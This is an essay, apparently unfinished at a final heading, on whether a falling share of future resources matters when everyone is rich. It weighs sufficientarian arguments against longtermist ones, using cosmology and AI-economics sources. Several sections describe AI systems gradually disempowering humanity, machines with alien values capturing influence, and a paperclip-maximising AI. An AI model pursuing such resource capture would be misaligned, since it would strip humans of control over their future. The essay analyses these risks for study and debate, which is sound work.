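# Does a Shrinking Share of the Future Matter if Everyone Is Well Off? Resources, Influence and Long-Run Values

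## How people can grow richer while their share shrinks

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make almost everyone richer while leaving most people with a smaller share of the world's wealth and less say in how it is used. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much that would matter. If a person's life is excellent and secure, it isn't obvious what they lose when somebody else's wealth grows faster. Whether they lose anything important depends on the difference between amounts and shares, and on how much weight people should give to the very distant future.

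A share is the fraction of all resources, or of all influence, that a person or group holds. The absolute amount is what they hold in some fixed unit, such as dollars, watts or hectares. Relative decline is a fall in share, which can happen while the absolute amount rises.

### A worked case

Suppose a group holds 10% of everything there is to own. The total then grows a million-fold, and over the same period the group's share drops to 0.01%. If the total starts at 100 units, the figures look like this:

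| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 times larger |
| The group's share | 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 times smaller |
| The group's holdings | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 times larger |
| Everyone else's holdings | 90 | 99,990,000 | 1,111,000 times larger |

A group's holdings equal its share multiplied by the total. If its share shrinks by a factor of a thousand while the total grows by a factor of a million, its holdings grow by a factor of a thousand. The group grows richer whenever the total grows by a larger factor than the share shrinks. With million-fold growth, a group that started with 10% could see its share fall to 0.00001% before its holdings were back to their original level.

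If all this took a century, the total would grow by about 14.8% a year and the group's holdings by about 7.2%. No country has kept up 7% growth for a hundred years, so the group's members would be getting richer at an unprecedented rate, but their share would still fall by almost 7% every year.

They are a thousand times richer than they were, but they have only a thousandth of the 10 million units that a steady 10% share would have given them, so whether they have gained or lost depends on the comparison. Everyone else together used to hold nine units for each one of theirs and now holds 9,999.

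The phrase "a thousand times richer" is true of things that growth can multiply, such as medicine, computing or manufactured goods, but not of things in fixed supply, like land in a particular city. If everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on that land, the group's portion of it falls from 10% to 0.01%, and the extra wealth makes no difference. Part of people's ordinary standard of living therefore depends on their share, unless they already own the scarce things they need.

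### Why AI could produce this pattern

Most people live by selling their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other jobs, but AI could compete with people across nearly all cognitive work at once. The money that now pays wages would then go to whoever owns or directs the machines. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that workers would also lose bargaining power. Large undertakings have always needed large workforces (the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million), and the people in charge had to convince those workers that the project was at least acceptable. An AI workforce would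 remove that need and leave strikes with little force.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a wider process they call gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without AI suddenly seizing control. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well today partly because of voting and consumer choice, but more because no economy, culture or government has ever been able to run without people. States built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Losing influence over one system would also speed up its loss in others. For example, firms that profit from replacing people could spend the profits on shaping policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues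 expect the loss of influence to become effectively irreversible, and they think it could end in human extinction.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs inside a rich economy. In "relative disempowerment", people keep a great deal of wealth through capital ownership, redistribution or a universal basic income, while AI systems command a growing share of resources and make more of the decisions. In this second outcome, the group whose share shrinks is humanity as a whole. Their cultural example is the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. Kulveit and colleagues regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level.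 Someone who thinks a small share is enough would have to reject that judgement.

Jedlička (2026) criticises the forecast in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that the feedback loops in such scenarios only ever make things worse. People in them slide towards catastrophe without noticing, organising or fighting back, which is not how societies have usually responded to disruptive technology. On this account, people still decide whether to use what an invention makes possible. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, since they expect AI to weaken people's ability to coordinate, but they offer this as a mechanism and have no historical case of it happening in full. 80,000 Hours also lists ways power could stay spread out, for example if competition keeps giving ordinary consumers access to strong models.

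These are good reasons to doubt that the decline is inevitable, but they have no bearing on whether it would be bad. That question is worth asking as long as the decline is a real possibility. It applies whether the faster-growing holdings belong to AI systems, a few companies or one government, although people may reasonably feel differently about each.

### How large the total could become

The argument that share matters in itself draws mostly on longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-run future are a major, perhaps the main, consideration in what people should do now. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes this future as thousands or even millions of years, whereas ordinary calls for long-term thinking look ahead decades or a century. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a stronger version, that impact on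 the far future is the most important feature of actions today.

Greaves and MacAskill base their case on how many people may live in the future. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years with ten billion lives per century, about 10<sup>14</sup> people are still to come. If it settles the Milky Way, the estimate they use rises to 10<sup>36</sup>, and higher still if digital minds can be conscious. Even a 0.01% chance of that larger future adds 10<sup>32</sup> lives to the expected total. They accept that this way of treating tiny probabilities is controversial and that their argument may fail without it. For the question of shares, though, the size of the future matters less than the fact that somebody will decide what to do with it. Long-run influence is the power to affect which values govern the use of resources over such long periods.

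Million-fold growth is probably unrealistic on Earth alone, at least if measured by energy. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts. A million times that is roughly sixty times all the sunlight that reaches Earth, but only about one part in thirty million of what the Sun gives off. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that settling the solar system would give people over two billion times as much sunlight as they have now. Energy is a crude proxy for wealth, since people can learn to get more value from each watt. Still, the comparison suggests that the worked case would not require anyone to leave the solar system.

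The accelerating expansion of the universe sets a hard limit on how much of it we can reach. A light signal that leaves Earth today can only ever reach galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe, and it is also known as the accessible universe. Ord calculates that it contains 17.5 billion galaxies, rounded to 20 billion because galaxy counts are uncertain, and between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> stars. It holds less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia article on cosmology, places the boundary at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift measures how far expansion has stretched a galaxy's light), so most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already out of reach.

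The figure of 20 billion is an upper limit, and the real number could be much lower. Spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach about 20 million galaxies, a thousandth as many. Each year of delay puts only about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion. These estimates assume the standard model of cosmology, and Ord notes that the limits may not hold if dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, behaves differently than the model assumes.

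While total resources are growing, a group can lose share and still gain in absolute terms. Once the total reaches its limit, growth can no longer make up for a lost share. If that limit is 20 billion galaxies, a 10% share is two billion galaxies and a 0.01% share is two million. Two million galaxies would keep any group in comfort many times over, but the group would have only a thousandth of the influence it would have had with 10%.

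### Reasons to mind a falling share

Most of the reasons people give for minding a falling share have nothing to do with the distant future. One is envy, or concern for status. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, mocks this concern and asks readers to give up their dreams of "owning a bigger moon than everyone else" and try to do some good for the future. Rank does matter to people's happiness, and growth cannot raise everyone's rank, because one person can move up only if another moves down. Someone can therefore be very rich and still unhappy about their rank, but that is a different concern from what will become of the galaxy.

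Loss of income is a more serious reason to worry about a shrinking share. Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities became unaffordable, while total output kept climbing. The harm in that scenario is that people can buy less. This gives them good reason to want a guaranteed share, meaning a fixed portion of resources that they cannot lose and that includes the scarce things they live on, but it doesn't give them reason to want a large one.

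People might also fear that whoever holds nearly everything will one day take the rest. 80,000 Hours grants that people without political power could still be very well off, but only if the powerful chose to allow it, and good intentions may not last once nobody can punish a broken promise. This may be the most pressing worry in practice. But it is a worry about whether the promise would be kept, and someone could share it completely while thinking that a small share would be plenty if it were.

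Status, income and safety are all welfare reasons, because they concern how well a person's own life goes. The influence reason remains even when these are set aside. Imagine a woman who doesn't care about rank, whose group is a thousand times richer than before, and whose guarantee is unbreakable. She believes that distant galaxies ought to hold as many flourishing lives as possible, or perhaps that people ought to leave them alone. With a 10% share, her group could act on its beliefs in two billion galaxies, and with 0.01% it could do so in two million. Her own life would be the same either way, so if she minds the difference, it is because of what happens in the other galaxies. She would have no complaint if their owners did what she would have done, whereas a person who wanted the biggest moon would still be upset.

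On one view, a small guaranteed share is enough, because even 0.01% of the future's vast resources would give an excellent life to everyone who holds part of that share. More resources would then add little, at least to values that a limited amount can almost fully satisfy, so a wise group would care far more about securing the guarantee than about enlarging the share.

On the longtermist view, whoever controls resources decides how they are used to shape the long-run future, so a group whose share shrinks loses some of that influence, however well its members live. If twice the resources, well used, do twice as much good, then a thousand-fold fall in the group's share could prevent nearly all the good it might have done, and its members' comfort would make up for almost none of that loss.

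## The case that a small guaranteed share is enough

People who would accept a small share of the future think that a person can have enough, and that once everyone does, it matters little or not at all who holds the rest. They rarely claim that inequality is good. Philosophers call the moral version of their view sufficientarianism.

### Having enough and having as much

Harry Frankfurt gave sufficientarianism its best-known defence in a 1987 article, *Equality as a Moral Ideal*. He argued that morality requires everyone to have enough, but not to have equal amounts. On this account, people at the bottom of an unequal society are harmed only by having too little, and inequality often looks like the problem because they usually do have too little. Someone with $100 has a thousandth of what a person with $100,000 has, and a millionaire has a thousandth of what a billionaire has, but only the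 person with $100 needs help. Frankfurt set the standard fairly high. People have enough money when they are content with what they have, or could reasonably be content, because nothing wrong with their lives comes from a lack of money.

Casal (2007), in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough*, replied by splitting the doctrine into two claims. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to live above some threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that once they do, further principles of distribution, such as equality, have no relevance. Few philosophers reject the positive thesis. Casal objects that the reasons for ensuring people have enough do not show that inequality in what is left over makes no difference. For example, a tax that takes more from the poorer of two people well above the threshold seems unfair, but someone who accepts the negative thesis cannot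 explain why. Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, reports Casal's conclusion that sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority (the principle that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is) but cannot replace them. Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, still holds that the two theses together face "decisive objections" when applied within a single generation.

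The objection matters for the argument about shares because, after million-fold growth, nearly everyone could be above any threshold that a philosopher has proposed. Anyone who said that a small share is enough would then be relying on the negative thesis, because the positive thesis would not settle the question.

Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, replaces the negative thesis with a weaker claim. Our reasons to give people more change abruptly when they reach the threshold but do not vanish, so lifting someone out of poverty is urgent in a way that making a comfortable person richer is not. Vandamme, in *Why not More Equality?*, points out that this leaves Shields agnostic about inequality among the well off, whereas Frankfurt was indifferent to it. Shields's claim is easier to defend, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Someone who holds it can say that humanity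 should secure a good minimum for everyone before debating the rest, but not that debating the rest is pointless.

In *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, Axelsen and Nielsen (2015) keep the negative thesis but make the threshold more demanding. On their account, people have enough only when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in every central area of life, including health, education, social relations and political freedom, and a surplus in one area cannot make up for a shortfall in another. Some of these goods are positional, meaning that their value to one person depends on how much others have. Axelsen and Nielsen imagine a society that gives one class of citizens two votes each and everyone else one. The people with one vote have as many votes as before but less influence and standing, so they no longer have enough. Food and housing are different, because a neighbour's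 bigger house does not make anyone else's house less adequate as shelter. On this account, someone could accept a tiny share of the galaxies and still object to having a tiny share of the votes on decisions that affect them.

Some sufficientarians also try to explain why inequality among rich people bothers us anyway. According to Vandamme, the philosopher Roger Crisp suspects that the cause is envy and thinks that judgements of justice should come from compassion, which we don't feel for a rich person whose neighbour is richer. Vandamme replies that a judgement can be correct whatever feeling prompted it, and that professional philosophers who find sufficiency good enough for other people are mostly comfortably off themselves.

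Sufficiency is easier to defend when people live far apart in space or time. According to Casal, its defenders can argue that generations far apart can hardly dominate or exploit one another, and that most people would find it odd to worry that somebody in another galaxy was better off. In the future that longtermists have in mind, people might actually live in other galaxies.

### What a small fraction of a vast total can buy

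Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, reach a similar conclusion without taking a side on equality. They ask how the arrival of superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in general, should change how much people with many different moral views value sharing. They answer that going from no share to a small one matters most.

Part of the argument is that a small share of a much larger economy could support everyone. Giving $40,000 a year to each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 would have cost about $300 trillion, two to four times what the world then produced. If world output doubled roughly six times, to about $6 quadrillion a year, 5% of it would cover that cost. Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, but Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that after human-level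 machine intelligence the economy could double every year or even every month.

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its GDP would give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. Whether it gave 0.1%, 1% or 10% might not matter much, but it would matter enormously if it gave nothing. They call the willingness to give at least a tiny share "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a quantity as small as you like. It makes sense today to want people to be more generous on average, but they think the priority in a vastly richer world should be to reduce the chance that whoever is in control has no generosity at all.

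The same reasoning applies to more than income. Bostrom and colleagues call some values "resource-satiable", meaning that a limited amount of resources can satisfy them almost fully. Suppose a government planner cares mostly about what meat-eaters want and very slightly about animals. While the country is fairly poor, the planner allows factory farming because it keeps meat cheap. As the country grows richer, discouraging it by law becomes such a small sacrifice that even a slight concern for animals is enough to make the planner act, whereas a planner with no such concern never would. Bostrom and colleagues would give a small share of a very rich world to any satiable value that has some support, that nobody directly opposes, and that loses out today only because resources are short. Their list includes art, community projects and help for wild animals.

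Bostrom and colleagues suspect that power has diminishing returns too. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of having power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and otherwise have power over none. Both options give power over one life on average, so this preference shows an aversion to gambling with power. If they are right, a small, secure amount of influence gives most people most of what they want from influence. They offer this as a plausible guess about typical individuals, without survey evidence. It is a better fit for people who want to run their own lives than for people who want influence for the sake of a cause.

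### Sharing the world with digital minds

The claim that a small share is enough is harder to defend when others have a strong moral claim to everything, rather than just being rich. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) examines this case. It considers conscious minds running on computers that could be "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more welfare from the same resources than any human can. Such minds could copy themselves quickly, live on very little, and run fast enough to experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Engineers could also design them to enjoy pleasures that don't fade through boredom. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. In a shortage, that is a powerful argument for giving the energy to the digital minds.

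A utilitarian who simply adds up welfare would have to hand them everything, and let humanity die out once people were no longer useful. Milder principles lead to trouble as well. If digital minds had an equal right to a basic income and multiplied quickly, the payment would soon fall below what a human body needs to survive. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the world's resources:

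| Policy | To humans | To digital minds | Judged by total welfare | Judged from an ordinary human standpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Far worse than B | Best |
| B | 0% | 100% | Best | Disastrous |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as B | Perhaps over 90% as good as A |

Policy C scores so well because the two standards place different values on additional resources. Someone who adds up welfare counts every galaxy equally, so losing 0.01% of the resources loses about 0.01% of the value. An ordinary person gains a great deal from the first part of an enormous fortune and little from the rest, and 0.01% of that fortune would still be many orders of magnitude more than everything people own today. Each side can therefore give the other nearly all of what it wants while losing little by its own standard. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it makes sense, in advance,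 to give up some chance of A and some chance of B for a better chance of C. This would also hedge against moral error, since nobody can be sure which standard is right, and it would give both sides less to fight over.

### Twenty-five million stars each

Shulman and Bostrom don't derive the 90% figure, but it can be checked roughly. On Ord's upper estimate, a 0.01% share comes to 2 million galaxies, or one for every 4,000 of the roughly 8 billion people now alive. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars, each person's portion is 25 million stars. A star like the Sun gives off about thirty trillion times the power humanity now uses.

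Lower estimates make little practical difference. Bostrom and colleagues put the number of reachable stars at between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup>, which would give each person 12,500 to 1.25 million. At a tenth of light speed, which Ord also considers, each person would get about 25,000. Population growth is a bigger problem, because the 0.01% also has to support everyone's descendants. But even a human population a million times larger would have 25 stars per person on the upper estimate.

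Now suppose the holding shrinks tenfold, from 25 million stars to 2.5 million. How much worse the owner's life becomes depends on how quickly the returns to wealth diminish. Let *x* be a person's wealth as a multiple of today's average, and suppose welfare is 1 − 1/*x*, which is 0 at today's average and can never exceed 1. A person a hundred times richer than today's average has a welfare of 0.99, and a tenfold cut lowers it to 0.9, which they would notice. For someone a million times richer than today's average, the same cut lowers welfare by 0.000009. At 25 million stars, the loss is far too small for anyone to feel.

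Economists often use a logarithmic rule instead, on which every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. A tenfold cut therefore always removes that same amount, however rich the person is. If each star shone like the Sun, and if power can stand in for wealth, the owner of 25 million stars would have about 6 × 10<sup>30</sup> times the power the average person uses today, or nearly 31 tenfold increases. Losing one of them would take back about 3% of the gain in welfare.

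Under the logarithmic rule, dividing up the entire accessible universe would bring each person almost 35 tenfold increases, so a 0.01% share would provide about 88% of the benefit of having everything. Shulman and Bostrom's "90+%" requires returns to diminish slightly faster than that, which is a modest assumption about a person's own comfort. Under the rule with a ceiling, the share would provide nearly all of the benefit.

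### Moons and the permanent underclass

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, applied this kind of reasoning to individual lives in January 2026. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* responded to a fear, then spreading among well-off people in Silicon Valley, that anyone who did not get rich before AI made human work obsolete would belong to a "permanent underclass". Alexander thinks that most possible futures end in either human extinction or abundance for everyone, and that a few oligarchs own everything in only a small share of them. He argues that ordinary people would be fine even then. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander describes the reader's worst case as "owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies".

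Most of the essay is about how else to spend the next few years. Alexander expects historians across millions of galaxies to study the people alive today, and recommends doing something worth remembering. St Veronica, who by tradition gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face, has churches and a feast day, while nobody remembers the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. This advice replaces one kind of standing with another, and is still about how a reader's own life will turn out and how it will look.

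Alexander gave the figures behind the joke in a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in shares becomes $2.5 million. That investor loses no share, so a person with no savings is a better test. After hundredfold growth, 1% of all wealth would equal everything that exists today, and after million-fold growth 0.0001% would. Redistributing that much would keep people without capital as well off as they are now, at least in the things that growth can multiply. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, and Alexander expects the future rich to manage the smaller figure. On this view, moving from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune before the change would bring little except pride.

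Alexander admits that people whose jobs disappear early could have a very bad time before the growth arrives. In the follow-up, Alexander also separates personal poverty from gradual disempowerment, coups by AI company executives and rule by a tiny group of the very rich. Alexander calls these "serious concerns" that have more to do with democracy, freedom and the meaning of life, and says the right response is to fight them. So the moon essay is good evidence that a small share can provide a comfortable life, but Alexander does not argue that control of the future is unimportant. In *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critic complains that AI 2040, a recent plan for the arrival of advanced AI, treats a rich but permanent underclass as tolerable. If the critic is right, AI 2040 does take that further step.

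### Keeping the share, and living with what others do

A small share is enough only if its owners can keep it. Shulman and Bostrom say the "greater challenge" is creating an arrangement that stops humans and digital minds from trampling each other later, and that describing a future in which both flourish is easier. Faster and more capable digital minds would far outnumber humans. If those minds could vote, they could end the payments to humans and rewrite property law.

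As a remedy, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the bargain and who build the same wish into their successors. They see a moral difficulty in designing someone to consent. Many people would object to parents who engineered their children's genes to make them deferential, although parents teach children respect all the time. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, since there is no natural default, and that careful design might avoid the inner conflict a human child would suffer. They also note that societies already pay to protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as white rhinos and the British Royal Family. Their proposal still depends on the designers getting it right and on every later generation of minds upholding the bargain, and a sceptic in *on owning galaxies*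 doubts that today's property rights would survive the arrival of such AI.

Alexander's version is less secure because it rests on charity and ordinary redistribution, and donors and governments can change their minds. Bostrom and colleagues mention two ways to secure epsilon-magnanimity. Either many people with different values each keep some real influence, or at least one extremely powerful actor happens to be generous. Relying on a generous actor means trusting that actor to stay generous indefinitely. Spreading influence widely is safer, but then people's small share of wealth depends on their share of power not shrinking too far.

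Even a perfect guarantee that everyone has enough doesn't settle who should get the rest, or whether anyone should. Casal (2024) argues that once everyone has enough, people lose their best excuse for damaging nature further. Applied to space, that argument might support leaving most galaxies alone.

Policy C looks good by both standards partly because the 99.99% goes to minds that turn those resources into enormous amounts of welfare. If the resources went instead to owners who left the galaxies empty, the outcome would still score over 90% by the human standard, because people's own lives would be the same, but nearly all the welfare behind the 99.99% score would be gone. If the owners filled the galaxies with suffering, the result would be worse than leaving them empty. Shulman and Bostrom partly allow for this, since they want any compromise to include measures against the mass production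 of misery, even if that leaves humans somewhat worse off.

Bostrom and colleagues' planner shows the same limit on a smaller scale. The planner's slight concern for animals was enough to change the law because the planner made the law for everyone. A person with 25 million stars could forbid factory farming around all of them but would have no say over the other 99.99% of the accessible universe.

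## The longtermist case that a falling share is a loss in itself

A person with 25 million stars lacks nothing for a good life, and longtermists don't dispute that. What bothers them is the stars the person does not have, and what happens around those. Their argument has five steps:

1. The resources that people could ever reach are vast but finite.
2. Whoever holds those resources will decide how to use most of them.
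3. Some uses are enormously better than others.
4. So when a smaller share of the resources serves a set of values, the future contains less of what those values count as good.
5. The holders' own comfort does not make up for this, because the loss lies in what happens to resources that other people hold.

A fall in a group's share is therefore a loss by the group's own standards, even if all its members live very well.

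The argument does not need any particular moral theory. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures* that people can care how the long-run future goes whether or not they believe in objective moral facts. Someone who believes in them can take the word "good" at face value, and someone who doesn't can read it as whatever they would want after careful reflection. The drawback is that the argument works equally well for values that most people would hate. Shares always add up to 100%, so when one group's share falls, the share held by others rises, and a fanatic whose movement dwindles has suffered a loss in exactly this sense.

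### How growth hides the loss

The argument would be much weaker without premise 1. In the worked case of million-fold growth in a century, one group keeps its 10% share while another's falls to 0.01%, as before, and then holds steady.

| | Group that keeps 10% | Group that falls to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 units | 10 units |
| After 100 years | 10 million units | 10,000 units |
| After 150 years, if growth continues | 10 billion units | 10 million units |
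| When the accessible universe has no unclaimed galaxies left | 2 billion galaxies | 2 million galaxies |

The second group's resources would never have fallen. An economy growing at this pace multiplies a thousandfold every fifty years, so if growth continues, the second group reaches 10 million units fifty years after the first. If growth never ended, losing 99.9% of its share would set a group back fifty years, and a patient group might not mind.

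In a finite universe, growth ends. Once all 20 billion galaxies have owners, a group can gain one only from another owner, so the second group's two million will not grow however long it waits. From then on, a group's share determines how many galaxies it has. The decline in the second group's share, which seemed merely relative during the years of growth, has left it with 1.998 billion fewer galaxies than it would have had if its share had held.

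This can fairly be called a forgone gain rather than a loss, since the group still ends up with far more than it started with. But the distinction does not matter to someone who cares what the galaxies are used for, because a galaxy that stays barren contains none of what might have filled it, whether or not the group ever had a claim to it.

A falling share can lose a group more galaxies than a very long delay in expanding into space. Ord calculates that people would lose about 0.2% of the galaxies they could otherwise reach by waiting 10 million years before setting out, and about 80% by waiting 10 billion years. The group whose share falls from 10% to 0.01% loses 99.9% of its galaxies, so by its own standards it would do better to keep its 10% and have everybody wait 10 billion years. A longtermist therefore has little reason to hurry into space and a strong reason to care how resources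 are divided when expansion begins.

There may be ways around the limit. Ord mentions that if people could extract usable energy from dark energy, the supply would grow without bound as the universe expands, though nobody knows whether that is possible. People could also learn to do more with each galaxy. For example, computers need less energy to erase information when their surroundings are colder, so a civilisation that waited for the universe to cool might do vastly more computing with the same fuel. But the cooling stops after roughly 1.4 trillion years. And an improvement that everyone can use multiplies every galaxy's output by the same factor, so the group with 0.01% would still get a thousandth of what it could have had.

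### Christiano on values as owners

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out an early version of premise 2 in *Machine intelligence and capital*. He asks which values control resources, rather than which people own them. A set of values controls resources if people or machines are using those resources to serve it. These values include both utilitarianism and one politician's self-interest, and Christiano expects the idealistic ones to control only a small share of resources.

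Christiano starts with a deliberately naive model in which today's resources produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls today's resources controls what they produce. If everyone reinvested everything, the world would grow and shares would never change. If some people spend part of their returns, their share falls, until the people with the most patient values control nearly everything. In the worked example, everyone earns the same return and everyone outside the declining group reinvests all of it. The declining group could then lose 99.9% of its share in a century, without any theft or bad luck, by spending a little over half its returns each year on living well.

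The model has been a poor description of the world so far. Christiano thinks that who was rich a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on the world today, mainly because the most valuable resource is people, and nobody controls the next generation. Children don't reliably share their parents' values. Someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of world output, because most output goes to wages, and governments tax what the owner receives. Owners also die, and they struggle to find successors who want exactly what they wanted.

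Machine intelligence could reverse each of these. Owners might be able to set their machines' values directly. Machines would do the labour, so someone with 1% of the machines would also collect 1% of the income from labour. If machines gained the vote, 1% of the electorate might share that owner's values, so politics would not tend to shrink the share. A machine with exactly its owner's values could manage the estate indefinitely. A group that held 1% when the machines arrived could then still hold 1% long afterwards.

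Christiano calls this plausible but far from certain, and offers it as a forecast, not a claim about how the world ought to be. The shakiest part is the assumption that owners will be able to choose their machines' values. If they can't, the outlook for their share is worse. Christiano is most troubled by the possibility that the same transition that locks in everyone's influence could first shift much of it to machines with alien values. This might happen without war or disaster, and Christiano, borrowing a contrast from Nick Bostrom, describes it as the world ending in a whimper instead of a bang. To readers who feel that open-minded people should welcome machines as fellow owners, Christiano answers that open-mindedness is itself a human preference, and that there is no more reason to expect it of machines than of bacteria or corporations.

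Premise 2 also has a physical side. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote the relevant part of *Better Futures*, think the first wave of settlement could capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available. This could happen if a settled solar system is easier to defend than to attack, because whoever sent the fastest early probes could then permanently hold what they reached. If AI drives very fast industrial growth, settlement could begin within years or decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse see risks in every way of dividing the resources. Allocating them first come, first served might leave them with a tiny number of owners, while dividing them equally would give many galaxies to people who squander them or use them to do harm.

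### Comfort without influence

The two sides disagree most sharply about premise 5. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, an AI turns everything into paperclips. In a milder version, the AI leaves the Solar System to its inhabitants, keeps them all rich, and turns only the rest of the accessible universe into paperclips. Anyone who thinks an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody will find little to regret in this, while longtermists will regret the loss of nearly everything the universe might have held. No calculation can settle this disagreement, but people already care about things they will never experience, as they show when they leave money to causes that will outlive them.

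In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander admits that it "may feel weird and bad" for a few immortal trillionaires to control most of the cosmos for eternity, even if a little redistribution kept everyone comfortable. He then quotes Rudolf Laine, whose essay on capital and ambition tries to explain what would be bad about it.

Laine does not think the danger is a lack of material comfort. Suppose American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people abroad. By Laine's estimate, their fortunes would have to double about sixteen times before that 1% could provide the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. If the economy doubled every few months, that would not take long.

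Laine fears that people without capital will no longer be able to change anything. At present, it is surprisingly hard to buy talent. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has far outperformed it. Once AI systems can do the work of the most talented people, and anyone with enough computers can run copies of them, money will buy results directly. Outsiders with good ideas but no fortune will then stop displacing the rich. In Laine's best case, the world becomes "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where everyone lives well on the proceeds of AI as Norwegians do on oil, and the only ambitions left are local and social.

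Laine's essay supports premise 5, because the people in this larger Norway have every comfort and no influence. But Laine values a society that newcomers can still change, and distrusts plans to work out the ideal arrangement and fill the universe with it. Laine would therefore object to a longtermist who wanted a bigger share for that purpose.

### How much the uses differ

Who owns a galaxy matters much only if some likely owners would use it better than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the differences are huge, partly because of scale. If every galaxy counts equally, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible.

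The rest is about what people do with the resources. Suppose an owner fills a galaxy with machines that feel constant bliss but have no knowledge, friendship or independence. Someone who thinks only experience matters could consider this close to the best possible use, while someone who also values the other things could consider it almost worthless. Some environmentalists would want to keep most of the galaxies as nature reserves, which other people would see as an enormous waste. There may be no safe option that scores well on most reasonable moral views.

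MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem with a toy model. Suppose the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03, because one low factor makes the whole product low. A future better than three quarters of the others scores about 0.034, which is about 7% of the 0.48 scored by a future better than 99.9% of them.

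This result depends on multiplying the factors. If they were averaged, most futures would land near the middle. The direct evidence is also thin. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey in which people compared the most intense experience of their lives with the second most intense, and more than half rated the first at least twice as high. That suggests the best experiences may be much better than ordinary ones, but the respondents were judging their own memories, which is weak evidence about the best use of a galaxy.

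*Beyond Existential Risk* challenges a related idea, that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless. One possible reason to believe this is that the best uses of resources are orders of magnitude better than most others, but the paper finds that reason inadequate. Premise 3 can survive the criticism because it doesn't require futures to fall into two groups. Shares matter most in mixed futures, where some resources are used well and others are wasted. If many owners divide up the galaxies, and one puts a tenth of the total to superb use while the others waste theirs, the future is a tenth as good as it could have been.

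How much a group loses when its share falls depends on how the other owners use their galaxies. Suppose a galaxy is worth 1 if the group uses it as it wants and *q*, by the group's standards, if somebody else owns it. If every galaxy counts equally and the group holds a share *s*, the average galaxy is worth *s* + (1 − *s*)*q*. The table shows the value of the whole future as a percentage of the best the group could hope for.

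| Worth of other owners' galaxies (*q*) | Group holds 10% | Group holds 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as the group's own) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 (nearly as good) | 91% | 90% |
| 0 (worthless) | 10% | 0.01% |
| −0.1 (somewhat bad) | 1% | −10% |

If the other owners do exactly what the group would have done, the group's share makes no difference. If they do nearly as well, a thousand-fold fall in that share lowers the value of the future by about one percentage point. The fall is a disaster only if the others do little or no good by the group's standards. A smaller share is therefore not harmful in itself, and anyone who worries about a falling share needs some view about what the new owners will do.

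### What a small share cannot prevent

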